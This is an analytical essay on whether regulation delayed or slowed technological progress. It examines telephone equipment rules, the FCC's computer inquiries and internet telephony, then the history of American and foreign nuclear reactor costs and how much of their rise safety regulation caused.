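Even after the Carterfone ruling, AT&T required customers from 1969 to put one of its protective devices between the telephone line and any outside equipment. This included modems, which turn a computer's data into sounds that a telephone line can carry. History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II* reports that more than 10,000 of these devices for modems were in use by January 1972. State regulators studied 1,523 cases of trouble and concluded that outside equipment had harmed telephone service. Five weeks later, the FCC found no statistically meaningful difference between that equipment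 and the telephone companies' own. In 1975 it decided to let customers directly connect equipment that manufacturers had registered as meeting its technical standards. Lawsuits delayed the new system until 1977, 21 years after the Hush-A-Phone ruling.

Before registration, AT&T supplied modems itself, and from 1969 customers could attach others through a protective device. Research networks could also lease lines. A former FCC official quoted in The IT Law Wiki therefore goes too far in arguing that without registration people could not have connected their modems and the internet would probably not have developed. The argument is more convincing for home users, who needed cheap modems that plugged straight into the wall.

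Of these cases, the attachment rules are the most likely to have caused a slowdown as well as a delay. They kept out competing designers for decades, so each generation of equipment may have improved less than it could have. After deregulation, prices fell and yearly sales of cordless telephones rose from about four million in 1985 to nine million in 1992, but these changes don't establish a slowdown, because electronics of every kind became cheaper in those years. Showing one would require comparing how fast the same equipment improved before and after 1977.

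### Keeping computing outside the telephone rules

As computers began to communicate over telephone lines, the FCC had to decide whether to regulate them too. In the 1960s it opened the first of its Computer Inquiries, and 55 companies responded. History of Computer Communications reports recurring complaints that the ban on attachments was too strict and that telephone companies had designed their prices for voice calls, not data. The FCC chose to leave data processing largely unregulated, but services that both processed data and transmitted messages remained in dispute.

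A second inquiry, begun in 1976, tried to separate regulated from unregulated services more clearly. Under the FCC's tentative decision of 1979, voice service would stay regulated and data processing would not. AT&T could sell unregulated services only through a separate subsidiary, so that it could not use its telephone monopoly against competitors. Companies could therefore sell computer services over regulated lines without asking the FCC to approve their prices, and commercial internet providers later benefited.

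The same policy of separation delayed AT&T's voice messaging, which combined a telephone call with computer storage. The policy encouraged new data companies, but only the telephone companies were ready to offer voice messaging to households. The inquiries helped the internet grow mainly because the FCC did not extend telephone regulation to computers, so they are not evidence that the internet grew under heavy regulation.

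### Old switchboards and shared networks

Long depreciation schedules, which gave telephone companies a reason to keep old equipment, may also have delayed the digital private switchboard, a computer-driven exchange for a single office building. Hausman and Sidak (2014) blame the schedules for its late arrival in the 1970s. They make this claim only in a footnote in *Telecommunications Regulation* and do not measure the delay.

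The slow replacement of equipment suggests a delay rather than a slowdown in the rate of improvement. If a company replaces its exchanges evenly over 40 years, the average exchange is 20 years old, compared with ten years old under a 20-year schedule. The longer schedule leaves the network ten years further behind the best equipment, but that gap does not keep growing. The Carterfone ruling also let customers avoid the delay for private switchboards by buying them from other manufacturers.

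Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, competitors could lease parts of a local phone company's network at prices based on cost. Hausman argued in 1997 that this would discourage risky projects. If a company spends $100 million on each of two new services, and one earns $250 million while the other earns nothing, it makes $50 million overall. But if competitors can buy the successful service at cost, the company gets back only about $100 million of its $200 million, so it would be better off building neither.

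Rosston replied that the FCC's rules allowed state regulators to include such risks in the price. Pakes thought the rules would probably hold back innovation but found Hausman's analysis incomplete. Hausman also had a stake in the dispute because he had testified for the local telephone companies.

Later events partly support him. In 2003, the FCC exempted new networks from the sharing rules. Verizon and the company now called AT&T soon began building fibre networks for homes and opened service in 2005. In Australia, by contrast, the main telephone company, Telstra, refused to build a similar network until regulators guaranteed how they would treat it. But the American companies also faced new competition from cable television firms, which were starting to sell broadband and telephone service. The timing suggests that the sharing rules delayed some fibre building by up to seven years, though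 competition from cable could explain part of the surge. The rules did not slow fibre technology itself, which manufacturers were also developing for long-distance networks.

### Did internet telephony bypass regulation?

Kurzweil's example of internet telephony was fair when he gave it in 2005. Internet telephony let people make calls without a traditional telephone company, and Hausman and Sidak describe cable firms using it to expand telephone service rapidly. A caller with a broadband connection could avoid the old, inflated long-distance prices, and a new company could enter the market without building a telephone network.

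But regulators had helped make this bypass possible. The FCC had let customers attach their own equipment and had kept data services largely outside the telephone rules. After Minnesota's utility commission issued an order against Vonage, an internet telephone company, the FCC ruled in 2004 that such service came under federal rather than state jurisdiction, as Ellig notes. Without that ruling, Vonage might have faced dozens of separate sets of state rules.

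Customers paid regulated prices for decades before home broadband let them avoid those prices by making internet calls. This worked only because the calls could travel over connections that people already had. A cellular company could not bypass the FCC this way, because every call needed frequencies that the agency controlled. Japan and the Nordic countries went ahead with cellular service, so the technology did flow around the obstacle in Kurzweil's sense, but Americans still had to wait until 1983.

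## When did nuclear power stop getting cheaper?

The cost of building an American nuclear reactor, per unit of power, halved about every six years at first, but rose for reactors begun after about 1967. The early decline was slightly faster than the fall in the cost of solar modules since 1980, and it happened while the government controlled almost every part of the business. Nuclear power is a harder test of Kurzweil's claim than computing or telephony because nobody in the United States can run a power reactor without a federal licence, whereas a caller can avoid a telephone company by using the internet.

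### Rapid advance under state control

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred private companies from using nuclear energy commercially and left them little access to technical data. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) calls the result a virtual government monopoly. A new five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the whole programme and gave priority to weapons.

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, mainly because officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would take the lead in civilian reactors. Companies could now own reactors under AEC licences, but the AEC still owned the fuel and lent it to them. In January 1955, it offered to do research for them in its own laboratories, subsidize some of their research and waive the fuel charge for seven years. The companies had to pay to build the plants. By August, five companies or groups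 of companies had announced plans. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had said in 1954 that nuclear electricity might become "too cheap to meter", but he meant the distant future and knew that high costs stood in the way.

The 1954 act required the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from it. AEC officials worried at least as much about too much regulation as about too little. The agency let companies start building before they had settled every safety question, then reviewed the plant again before allowing them to load fuel. In 1956, a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it would be safe, but the agency granted a construction permit anyway.

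The government therefore had nearly complete control over nuclear power in these years but did not regulate it very strictly. The early fall in costs shows that a technology can improve quickly when the government owns the fuel and decides who may build. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of demanding safety regulation, because the regulator was also the industry's sponsor.

Reactors also became much larger. American demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s produced tens of megawatts, or at most a couple of hundred, according to *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016). Between 1964 and 1967, utilities began building reactors of 600 to 800 megawatts under turnkey contracts, in which the manufacturer promises a finished plant at a fixed price. After 1970, reactors of about 1,000 megawatts became normal.

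The usual measure of a reactor's cost is its overnight cost, which is the construction cost excluding interest. *No Doing, No Learning*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that the overnight cost of early American demonstration reactors fell by 81% between 1954 and 1968. Overnight cost then rose by 187% for reactors begun between 1967 and 1972. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission still forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but the share has been about 20% since the late 1980s, as AI Impacts notes.

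### The reversal, country by country

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, measured the change with data on seven countries, which had built 58% of the world's power reactors. He plotted each reactor's overnight cost, in 2010 dollars per kilowatt, against the total capacity that the world had begun to build by then. He then fitted a curve of the form

cost = *a* × *X*^*b*

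where *X* is cumulative capacity. Each doubling of *X* multiplies the cost by 2^*b*, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^*b*. For American reactors begun before 1967, when the world total reached 32 gigawatts (GW), the learning rate was 23%. Afterwards it was −94%, so each doubling of world capacity nearly doubled the cost of an American reactor. Lang calculates that the cost rose about sevenfold between reactors begun in 1968 and those begun in 1978. It therefore doubled every three and a half years, an exponential trend in the wrong direction.

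Nuclear power stopped getting cheaper in the other countries one to five years later. The table gives the learning rates from the working-paper version of Lang's study, including rates based on each country's own cumulative capacity instead of the world's.

| Country | Before the turn (world capacity) | After the turn (world capacity) | After the turn (own capacity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | −94% | −102% |
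| Canada | 27% | −23% | −20% |
| France | 34% | −28% | −10% |
| West Germany | 28% | −82% | −62% |
| Japan | 35% | −56% | −35% |
| India | 7% | −54% | −8% |
| South Korea | none built | 33% | 12% |

Whether learning is measured against world capacity or a country's own capacity makes little difference for the United States and Canada but more for the other five countries. South Korea began building its first commercial reactor in 1972. Since then, world capacity has doubled slightly more than twice, while South Korea's own has doubled about five times. The same fall in cost therefore implies fast learning when measured against world capacity but modest learning when measured against South Korea's own. Lang also had to choose a turning point for each country, and he moved India's from 100 GW in the working paper to 128 GW in the published article. But no plausible choice would remove the reversal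 in the United States.

### Could reactors have cost a tenth as much?

Lang estimates that if the early trends had continued, nuclear power would have cost around 10% of what it actually did by 2015. At first sight, this looks impossible, because with a learning rate of 23%, the cost falls to a tenth only after 8.8 doublings of cumulative capacity. Starting from 32 GW, the world would have had to build more than 14,000 GW. By 2015 it had begun building only 497 GW, about four doublings, which would reduce the cost to 35% of its 1967 level.

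Lang's estimate depends more on the rise in costs after 1967 than on the further fall in his projection, because he compares that projection with the actual cost in 2015, not the cost in 1967. His American trend line falls from about $1,000 per kilowatt in 1967 to $349 at 497 GW, while the actual figure he uses for 2015 is $3,881. If the cost had stayed at its 1967 level, American reactors in 2015 would have cost about a quarter of what they did. The further learning he projects accounts for the rest of the gap.

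It is less certain whether learning would have continued at 23%. Costs per kilowatt fell while reactors were growing, and a large reactor doesn't need proportionally more land, staff and control equipment than a small one. Japan's first reactor, a 10-megawatt demonstration plant begun in 1960, cost about $12,400 per kilowatt. The far larger Japanese reactors begun through the late 1970s mostly cost between $1,300 and $2,400 per kilowatt. Growth from 50 to 800 megawatts may have produced much of the early saving. Builders could not repeat that growth, because another sixteenfold increase would have required a reactor of 12,800 megawatts, several times the size of any ever built.

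Lang argues that no physical or technical reason prevented the early rates from continuing. He points to American air travel, where costs fell at a learning rate of 27% between 1960 and 2013 while safety improved greatly. This shows that a complex, closely regulated industry can keep cutting costs for decades. It doesn't show that reactor builders would have done the same, and Lang did not investigate why their costs started to rise.

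Lang's estimate that more nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths from air pollution and other causes depends on still more assumptions. In that scenario, construction keeps accelerating as it did between 1960 and 1976, total electricity demand is unchanged, and nuclear plants replace all coal power and 76% of gas power by 2015. Lang calls this scenario unlikely. He estimates 4.2 million deaths prevented if the world had only kept adding 30 GW a year after 1985.

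### The dispute over the cost data

Lang took his costs from a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (not the economist who measured computing costs). Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power. The team collected the costs of 349 reactors to test the conclusion, drawn by critics of nuclear power, that reactors inevitably get more expensive as countries build more of them. Earlier studies had covered mainly the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s. The institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of the study, concludes that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

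In the study, the United States was the extreme case. Pielke (2026) reviews the same data in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* and reports that construction took 40 to 60 months for American plants completed in the 1960s and often 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s. Costs reached nearly $11,000 per kilowatt. Reactors unfinished when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979 had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants. But American costs varied widely. St. Lucie-2, in Florida, took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt.

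Koomey and colleagues criticized the study soon after it appeared. They objected most strongly to its use of overnight costs, which exclude interest, because interest is a large part of what a utility pays for a plant that takes years to build. If a utility borrows at 7% and spends the money evenly over the construction period, interest adds about 15% to the cost of a reactor that takes four years to build and about 70% to the cost of one that takes fourteen. For the two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, Pielke gives a total cost of about $35 billion, or $15,700 per kilowatt, and an overnight cost of about $10,800 per kilowatt.

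Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip replied in *Apples and oranges* (2017) that financing costs depend on interest rates and lending arrangements, which differ so much between countries and decades that they would hide any trend in construction costs. Lovering also said in an interview with Reimers, *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering* (2016), that American overnight costs rose even after correcting for longer construction times.

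Both sides have a point, because overnight cost is a better guide to whether builders became more efficient, while total cost is what a utility must compare with the cost of a coal or gas plant. The American trend goes in the same direction by either measure, though in the example above, adding interest makes the increase nearly 50% larger.

The critics' objection to the early reactors matters more for dating when costs stopped falling. They argue that small demonstration plants are a poor guide to the cost of a 1,000-megawatt reactor, and that the turnkey plants were also unusual. If the recorded cost of a turnkey plant is its fixed contract price, the manufacturer may have spent more than that to build it. Leaving out both groups would remove nearly all the evidence that American reactors ever got cheaper, so the rise in costs after 1967 is much better established than the fall before it.

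Koomey and colleagues also rejected any single learning curve for the whole world. Workers assemble most of a reactor on site, under one country's laws and institutions, so a builder in Ohio may learn little from one in Japan. This objection applies equally to Lang's use of world capacity. Koomey and colleagues also complained that nobody could check the data, but the Breakthrough Institute has since published the data.

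The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Lovering told Reimers that costs had risen in the United States, Germany, Canada and Japan. The critics accepted that South Korea's figures show costs falling, but warned that the figures came from the country's nuclear utility and that no outsider had audited them. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the increases elsewhere were avoidable.

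### France, South Korea and China

Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that the costs of France's nuclear programme rose substantially, even though conditions there should have made it a good place to learn. Grubler describes the programme as arguably the most successful in any industrialized country, with central decision-making, standardized designs, stable regulation and short construction times.

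*Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque, 2015) used figures for individual French plants from a 2012 government audit and found that earlier studies had overestimated the increase in costs. Later French reactors still cost more, but costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type. Koomey and colleagues object that the audit left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs, about an eighth of the true overnight total. If those costs were spread evenly over the reactors, leaving them out would understate the cost of each reactor without changing the trend. Most of the French increase seems to have come in steps, when the country moved to a larger or more complicated design.

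South Korea first imported large reactors, then built its own standard design many times. Pielke reports that the cost fell from $3,527 per kilowatt for the first reactor, begun in 1972, to $1,690 for a pair begun in 1997, a rate of halving about every 24 years. The next generation of larger reactors, begun between 2008 and 2013, cost somewhat more, between $1,762 and $2,061 per kilowatt, and took longer to build.

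The newest evidence comes from China. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that construction costs there had halved by the early 2000s and have remained largely stable since. From the 1960s to the 2000s, costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France. Chinese builders usually finish a reactor in five to six years.

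The Chinese figures are as hard to audit as the South Korean ones. In the seminar talk *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Liu explained that the team gathered total costs from news stories, industry reports and environmental filings, then removed interest, assuming a rate of 3.5%. They tried to use final costs, which can differ greatly from planned ones. The Taishan plant, for example, cost about 70% more than its builders first expected. Pielke describes a much steeper Chinese decline, from about $5,180 per kilowatt for a plant begun in 1987 to about $1,300 for the latest standard reactors. But that comparison uses only the two ends of the record and leaves out the expensive first reactors of new designs built in between.

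Liu attributes the fall in costs mainly to Chinese companies replacing foreign suppliers. Some Chinese-made parts cost half as much as imported ones. A country can make this saving only once for each part, which would explain why costs fell and then levelled off. Liu found no statistically significant learning from repeated construction of one of the two main Chinese designs.

Even the successes in South Korea and China hardly improved on the best early results. South Korea's cheapest reactors cost more per kilowatt than the roughly $1,000 that Lang's trend line gives for American reactors in 1967. The lowest Chinese figure, adjusted for inflation, is close to that level. Exchange rates and turnkey prices make the comparison rough, and newer reactors have more safety equipment. Still, a Kurzweil-style chart of the best price-performance achieved anywhere up to each date would be almost flat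 for reactors after the late 1960s.

### Existing reactors produced more

While new American reactors became too expensive to build, the existing ones ran better. Around 1980, the average American reactor produced a little over half the electricity it would have produced at full power all year. By the early 2000s, it produced about nine-tenths. Total output is consistent with the later figure. Pielke reports 769 to 809 terawatt-hours a year since 2006, and about 100 reactors of roughly 1,000 megawatts each could produce at most about 880.

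The improvement gave the country roughly 60% more electricity from each reactor without new construction. Such gains could not continue, because a reactor already producing 90% of its maximum output can produce at most 11% more.

Changes in economic regulation explain part of the increase. Under rate-of-return regulation, a utility could recover its approved costs from customers even if its reactor often stood idle. From the late 1990s, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers, which earned money only when they had electricity to sell. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) used operating records from individual reactors and found that deregulation and the accompanying mergers were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance. Owners achieved this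 mostly by shortening reactor shutdowns. In an earlier version (2011), they valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year.

The federal government kept regulating the safety of these reactors after their sale, so the gain suggests that economic regulation had held back performance and that performance could still improve under safety regulation. The mergers may explain some of the gain, since the three largest companies came to control a third of American nuclear capacity and could spread good methods among more plants. The 10% gain is only a small part of the improvement since 1980, so most of that improvement must have had other causes.

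### The dates of the turning points

Construction kept accelerating for several years after costs began to rise. According to Lang's figures, the capacity of reactors started worldwide each year peaked in 1976. The capacity entering service each year peaked at 40 GW in 1985 and then fell rapidly. American utilities began cancelling projects well before the Three Mile Island accident, and Koomey and colleagues count 40% of the country's cancellations before it. No American reactor begun after the accident entered service until Vogtle's new units in the 2020s.

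| Measure | Improved until | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| American construction cost | about 1967 | Rose about sevenfold by 1978 |
| Reactor size | early 1970s | Mostly 1,000 to 1,400 megawatts |
| New construction worldwide | 1976 | Fell |
| New capacity in service worldwide | 1985 | Fell, with no recovery by 2015 |
| South Korean construction cost | 1997 | Rose slightly |
| Chinese construction cost | early 2000s | Roughly stable |
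| Output per American reactor | early 2000s | Levelled off near nine-tenths of the maximum |
| American nuclear electricity | about 2006 | Flat |

Lang and Lovering's team both date a reactor's construction cost by the year construction began. A utility that started a reactor in 1968 spent most of the money in the following years and learned the final cost only at the end. This helps explain why utilities kept starting reactors until 1976, and it means that whatever raised the cost of a reactor begun in 1967 may have happened in the 1970s. The 1979 accident came too late to have started the increase, but the dates are consistent with new safety rules, the jump to much larger plants, or both as the cause.

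## How much of the rise in nuclear costs did regulation cause?

Regulation caused a substantial part of the rise in American reactor costs, but nobody has measured its share for a whole plant. The closest estimate is in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), which attributes about 30% of the cost increase of the containment building around the reactor to safety staff interfering with the work. The share for a whole plant is hard to isolate because safety rules multiplied while utilities ordered much larger plants, interest rates climbed and demand for electricity slowed.

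### How a safety rule raises costs

A rule that requires a thicker wall or a spare pump adds steel, concrete and labour. Builders also have to test and document the work. In the 1960s their practices were fairly informal, but during the 1970s federal quality standards became specific enough to cover how workers placed concrete and tested reinforcing steel.

A new requirement costs more if it is imposed after construction has started, because workers may have to tear out what they have just built. American reactors were especially exposed to this risk because the AEC allowed construction to start so early. In January 1972, the AEC began to reconsider its rules for emergency cooling systems, which keep a reactor core from melting in an accident. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) recounts that the hearings took 18 months and that the AEC then applied the new rules even to reactors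 that already had licences, which was rare for a major requirement.

Delay adds further costs. A building site needs engineers, supervisors and temporary buildings for as long as it stays open. If these cost $40 million a year, stretching construction from six years to ten adds $160 million to the cost of a plant with the same parts. The utility also pays interest for longer, but overnight cost excludes interest, so interest cannot explain the sevenfold rise in overnight cost that Lang calculated.

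The cost of a delay depends on when it happens as well as how long it lasts. A company waiting for a construction permit has spent little, but one that has borrowed $2 billion at 7% to build a plant pays $140 million in interest for each year the finished plant waits for an operating licence.

### The radiation rule

American law sets maximum radiation doses for workers and the public, and requires operators to keep exposure below those limits and "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, traces ALARA to the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at very low doses. Under that model, reducing even a tiny dose prevents some harm, so cost is the only reason to stop reducing it. Researchers can't easily check the model at low doses because they can't tell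 which cancers the radiation caused.

Critics of ALARA argue that it lets regulators require more protection whenever engineers save money. Suppose a reactor can produce electricity for four cents per kilowatt-hour when coal power costs six. The operator can afford more shielding, so a regulator can judge more shielding reasonable and keep requiring it until nuclear power costs six cents too. If engineers then find a way to save a cent, the regulator can require another cent's worth of protection. By this argument, nuclear power could never become much cheaper than its competitors.

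Defenders reply that cost-benefit tests limit what a regulator can ask for. Federal regulations define "reasonably achievable" partly by weighing the cost of an improvement against its benefit to public health. In 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had just taken over the AEC's safety work, set an interim value of $1,000 per person-rem avoided for evaluating equipment that reduces a plant's radioactive releases. A person-rem is a total dose of one rem across everyone exposed, such as a thousandth of a rem for each of a thousand people. A $500,000 filter that avoids 100 person-rem fails this test because its benefit is only $100,000. The calculation doesn't include the price of coal power or a saving on the turbine.

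That reply works well when engineers can calculate how a piece of equipment affects doses. It is less convincing for everyday work, where inspectors and plant staff may agree on extra precautions without calculating anything. Either way, ALARA is probably too narrow to explain most of the rise in construction costs. It deals with routine exposure, whereas containment buildings and emergency cooling systems exist mainly to deal with possible accidents and come under other rules. Other countries have also adopted the principle, as McDermott (2026) notes in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, so its wording alone can't explain why costs rose so much more in the United States than in South Korea.

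### Where the extra money went

Eash-Gates and colleagues studied 107 American reactors and found much the same steep rise in costs as Lang did. They first checked whether costs had fallen for particular designs even as the average rose, by looking separately at the four standard reactor designs that utilities had built in large numbers. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

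To find out what had become more expensive, the team used federal estimates for a plant with one Westinghouse reactor design, which stayed the same between 1976 and 1987. They divided the plant's cost into 61 items and calculated each item's share of the increase:

share of item *i* = (increase in the cost of item *i*) / (increase in the cost of the whole plant)

Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase. These are the costs of supporting construction, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, rather than the materials, labour and equipment that go into the plant. More expensive hardware therefore was not the main cause of the increase in those years.

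Some of the 72% certainly came from regulation, but the figure does not measure regulation's share. In 1988, the people who compiled the federal estimates blamed the spread of safety rules and companies' reactions to them, but also inflexible quality checks, too little time between engineering and construction, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. They attributed much of this to regulation, but did not estimate how much each cause contributed.

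Workers also got much less done. Between 1976 and 1987, the volume of material they installed per hour fell by 40% for steel and 50% for concrete. Productivity in American construction generally fell by only about 14%. In a survey at six nuclear sites, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours. They attributed 27% of that lost time to missing materials and tools, so about a fifth of all scheduled hours were lost for a reason that had little to do with safety rules.

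The team could analyze the containment building in more detail because it has a simple shape and its drawings are public. The cost of building it more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About four-fifths of the increase came between 1987 and 2017, the period in which Westinghouse introduced a new design, the AP1000. This reactor can cool itself in an emergency by natural air circulation, without relying on operators to act quickly. The air has to flow between the steel shell and the concrete around it, so each layer must stand on its own, and the steel became five times as thick.

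The researchers then assigned each change to the human activity behind it. They attributed roughly 30% of the increase to research and development, including the new design, and 30% to interference by the NRC's inspectors and other safety staff on site. They attributed the remaining 40% to what they call "worsening despite doing", a decline in workers' performance for reasons such as poor morale and supply problems.

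The 30% for safety interference may understate the effect of regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC required more documentation, and companies set up quality programmes in response. The team counted the resulting slowdown as research and development. It also put the thicker steel shell in that category, though safety was one of Westinghouse's aims. The 30% may also overstate the effect, because inspectors sometimes interrupt work that is defective, and a careful builder would have corrected those defects anyway.

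The estimate also covers only the containment, whose direct costs were 3% to 4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987. The data begin about nine years after the first reactors that became more expensive. The 30% therefore shouldn't be applied to the whole American cost increase.

In Lang's figures, a reactor begun in 1978 cost seven times the 1968 price, an increase of six times that price. Without regulation, reactors would have become 5.2 times as expensive if regulation caused 30% of the increase, and 2.8 times as expensive if it caused 70%. Costs would have stayed flat only if regulation caused the entire increase, and their earlier decline would have continued only if it caused even more than that.

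### Licensing before and after Calvert Cliffs

The "uranium triangle" of Benson's title is the alliance of electric utilities, the AEC and the friendly congressional committee that oversaw it. Opponents of nuclear power broke up this alliance in the 1970s, and Congress abolished both the agency and the committee. Benson used the archives of federal licensing cases to date the change in regulation, and found that regulatory scrutiny began to rise steeply around 1970. In November of that year, AEC staff published their first guides to help companies follow the growing body of rules. They issued 36 new guides on design and construction in 1973, and the NRC revised 30 in 1978. Some of the new guides may have explained old rules, so these counts probably exaggerate how fast the rules changed.

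The best-known legal change came in July 1971, when a federal appeals court sided with opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, who had sued the AEC under a new environmental law. The ruling required the AEC to write its own environmental review for each plant and consider more than radiation. Licensing stopped for 18 months while the agency complied. The table gives the average length of the reviews in Benson's data.

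| Timing of the review | Construction permit | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Finished before the ruling | 14 months | 21 months |
| Under way at the ruling | 40 months | 46 months |
| Began after the ruling | 33 months | 82 months |

The middle row probably exaggerates the disruption, because long reviews are more likely than short ones to be under way on any given date. The ruling cannot have started the trend, since reviews for construction permits were already getting longer in the late 1960s. The new environmental paperwork also cannot explain why reviews for operating licences kept getting longer through the 1970s.

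The ruling could still explain part of the rise in Lang's data, because reactors begun in the late 1960s could easily have been unfinished in 1971.

### Did state opposition cause the delays?

Benson also measured state governments' participation in licensing cases by counting the documents they filed. When participation was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher, the operating licence took about 9% longer, or about seven months at the post-1971 average. This result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the results for construction permits and for the total time from application to commercial operation were similar and statistically significant.

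Benson says that these methods do not show that state opposition caused the delays. A longer case gives a state more time to file documents, so the delay could have caused the participation. A badly run project might also attract opposition and take longer for its own reasons. In addition, the regulator reviewed the operating licence while the company was still building, so construction delays could have lengthened the review. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, construction stopped after the application was submitted, and the licences took extraordinarily long although the state had filed very few documents.

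Even if state opposition did cause delays, the 9% would not show how much of the national cost increase came from regulation. Benson measured time rather than money, and compared reactors whose reviews began in the same year. This removes anything that affected all of them equally, such as a new federal rule, so the comparison can help explain why one reactor waited longer than another but not why nearly all of them waited longer than before.

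Cohen concluded in a 1979 study, summarized by Benson, that most delays came from the NRC staff's own uncertainty about whether reactors were safe, which suggests that obstruction by opponents was not the main problem. Construction permits took about 11 months longer when opponents raised objections about accidents, but purely procedural objections had no clear effect.

The longer reviews may have made reactors safer. Benson found that a 1% longer review for an operating licence was associated with 0.4% fewer reports of safety incidents once the reactor was running. By that relationship, the near-quadrupling of review times in the table corresponds to 42% fewer reports. This is another correlation, though it held up when Benson controlled for the reactor's age, size and builder. Nordhaus adjusted the price of computing for better performance, but nobody adjusts the cost of a reactor for greater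 safety, so some of the apparent loss of progress may reflect safer reactors.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC paused licensing until February 1980 while its staff investigated the accident and reviewed the rules. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers' productivity at nuclear sites dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980. The drop came quickly and was far larger than the decline in the rest of the construction industry, so the accident is better evidence than Calvert Cliffs that a change in regulation raised construction costs.

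Regulators may not have caused all of the extra cost of reactors that were unfinished at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Those reactors were also newer and often larger, and troubled projects were more likely to still be unfinished. Costs were already rising before the accident, which made the problem worse.

### Other causes

Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates explain the cancellations better than they explain the rise in overnight costs. But they could still have raised overnight costs indirectly, by delaying construction. Benson lists financing problems and lower demand forecasts among the main reasons utilities delayed or suspended construction. During a delay, a utility has to keep paying for supervision and temporary buildings.

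The rush to larger plants best fits the date of the turning point. Utilities moved to much larger plants within a few years in the mid-1960s, so they had little chance to learn from one size before ordering the next. Larger cores also give off more heat after shutdown, which makes emergency cooling harder, so some of the new safety rules were a response to larger reactors. But larger plants cannot explain the cost increase that Eash-Gates and colleagues measured between 1976 and 1987, because they followed a single reactor design.

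A lack of standardization could explain more of that later increase. Two plants with the same reactor often had different buildings, pipes and turbines, and companies commonly started construction before finishing the designs. Benson found that three groups of standardized plants needed fewer amendments to their safety reports than other plants of their time, although there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. Some utilities might have standardized more if the rules had stayed the same for longer, so this cause is not fully separate from regulation.

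The quality of management also varied widely. St. Lucie-2, the Florida plant finished in six years, had the same federal regulator as plants that cost more than three times as much per kilowatt. State opposition and the date of construction account for some of the difference, but St. Lucie-2 shows that a competent builder could avoid much of the cost even in the worst period.

### Regulated reactors in other countries

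Reactor costs have risen by different amounts in countries that require safety licensing, as the records of South Korea, France and China show. This suggests that licensing does not always make reactors much more expensive. Eash-Gates and colleagues also cite research showing that Japan's costs were stable between 1980 and 2011, and add that Japan, South Korea and China have all built reactors faster than the global median since 1990. However, most of the cost data from these three countries have not been independently audited.

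This comparison shows that a country can license reactors without an American-style cost increase, but not that American regulation was harmless, because countries regulate in different ways. Benson cites political scientists who compared the United States with Japan and concluded that the American constitution gives opponents many more opportunities to block a decision. France and South Korea also each had a dominant utility that repeatedly ordered similar plants, so they differed from the United States in who built the plants as well as in how they were regulated.

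Costs also rose during the 1970s in Canada, West Germany and Japan, which each had their own regulator. This is evidence for causes the countries shared, such as the move to larger plants, although regulation could be one of them, because regulators learned from accidents in other countries. More recently, the Olkiluoto 3 reactor in Finland and Flamanville 3 in France both ran far over budget. France had built dozens of reactors by then, so a country with a good record can lose its advantage.

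The evidence best fits the view that the effect of regulation on costs depended partly on how Americans built reactors. Stricter rules would have raised costs anywhere, but they raised them more for companies that had started building large reactors with unfinished designs and had to change those designs during construction.

### The 2025 order to reform the NRC

The United States has begun to loosen its rules, which may eventually provide a better test of how much regulation raised costs. On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the new rules must include an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and "science-based radiation limits". Congress had already passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up licensing.

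The NRC finished the simpler changes first. In March 2026, it completed Part 53, a new licensing framework for advanced reactors that Congress had requested before the order. By May, it had completed five of the 27 rules it planned under the order, according to its review of the first year (NRC, 2026). In October, it finished a rule that lets companies support their applications with test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorized. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes this as the first major change to reactor regulations under the order.

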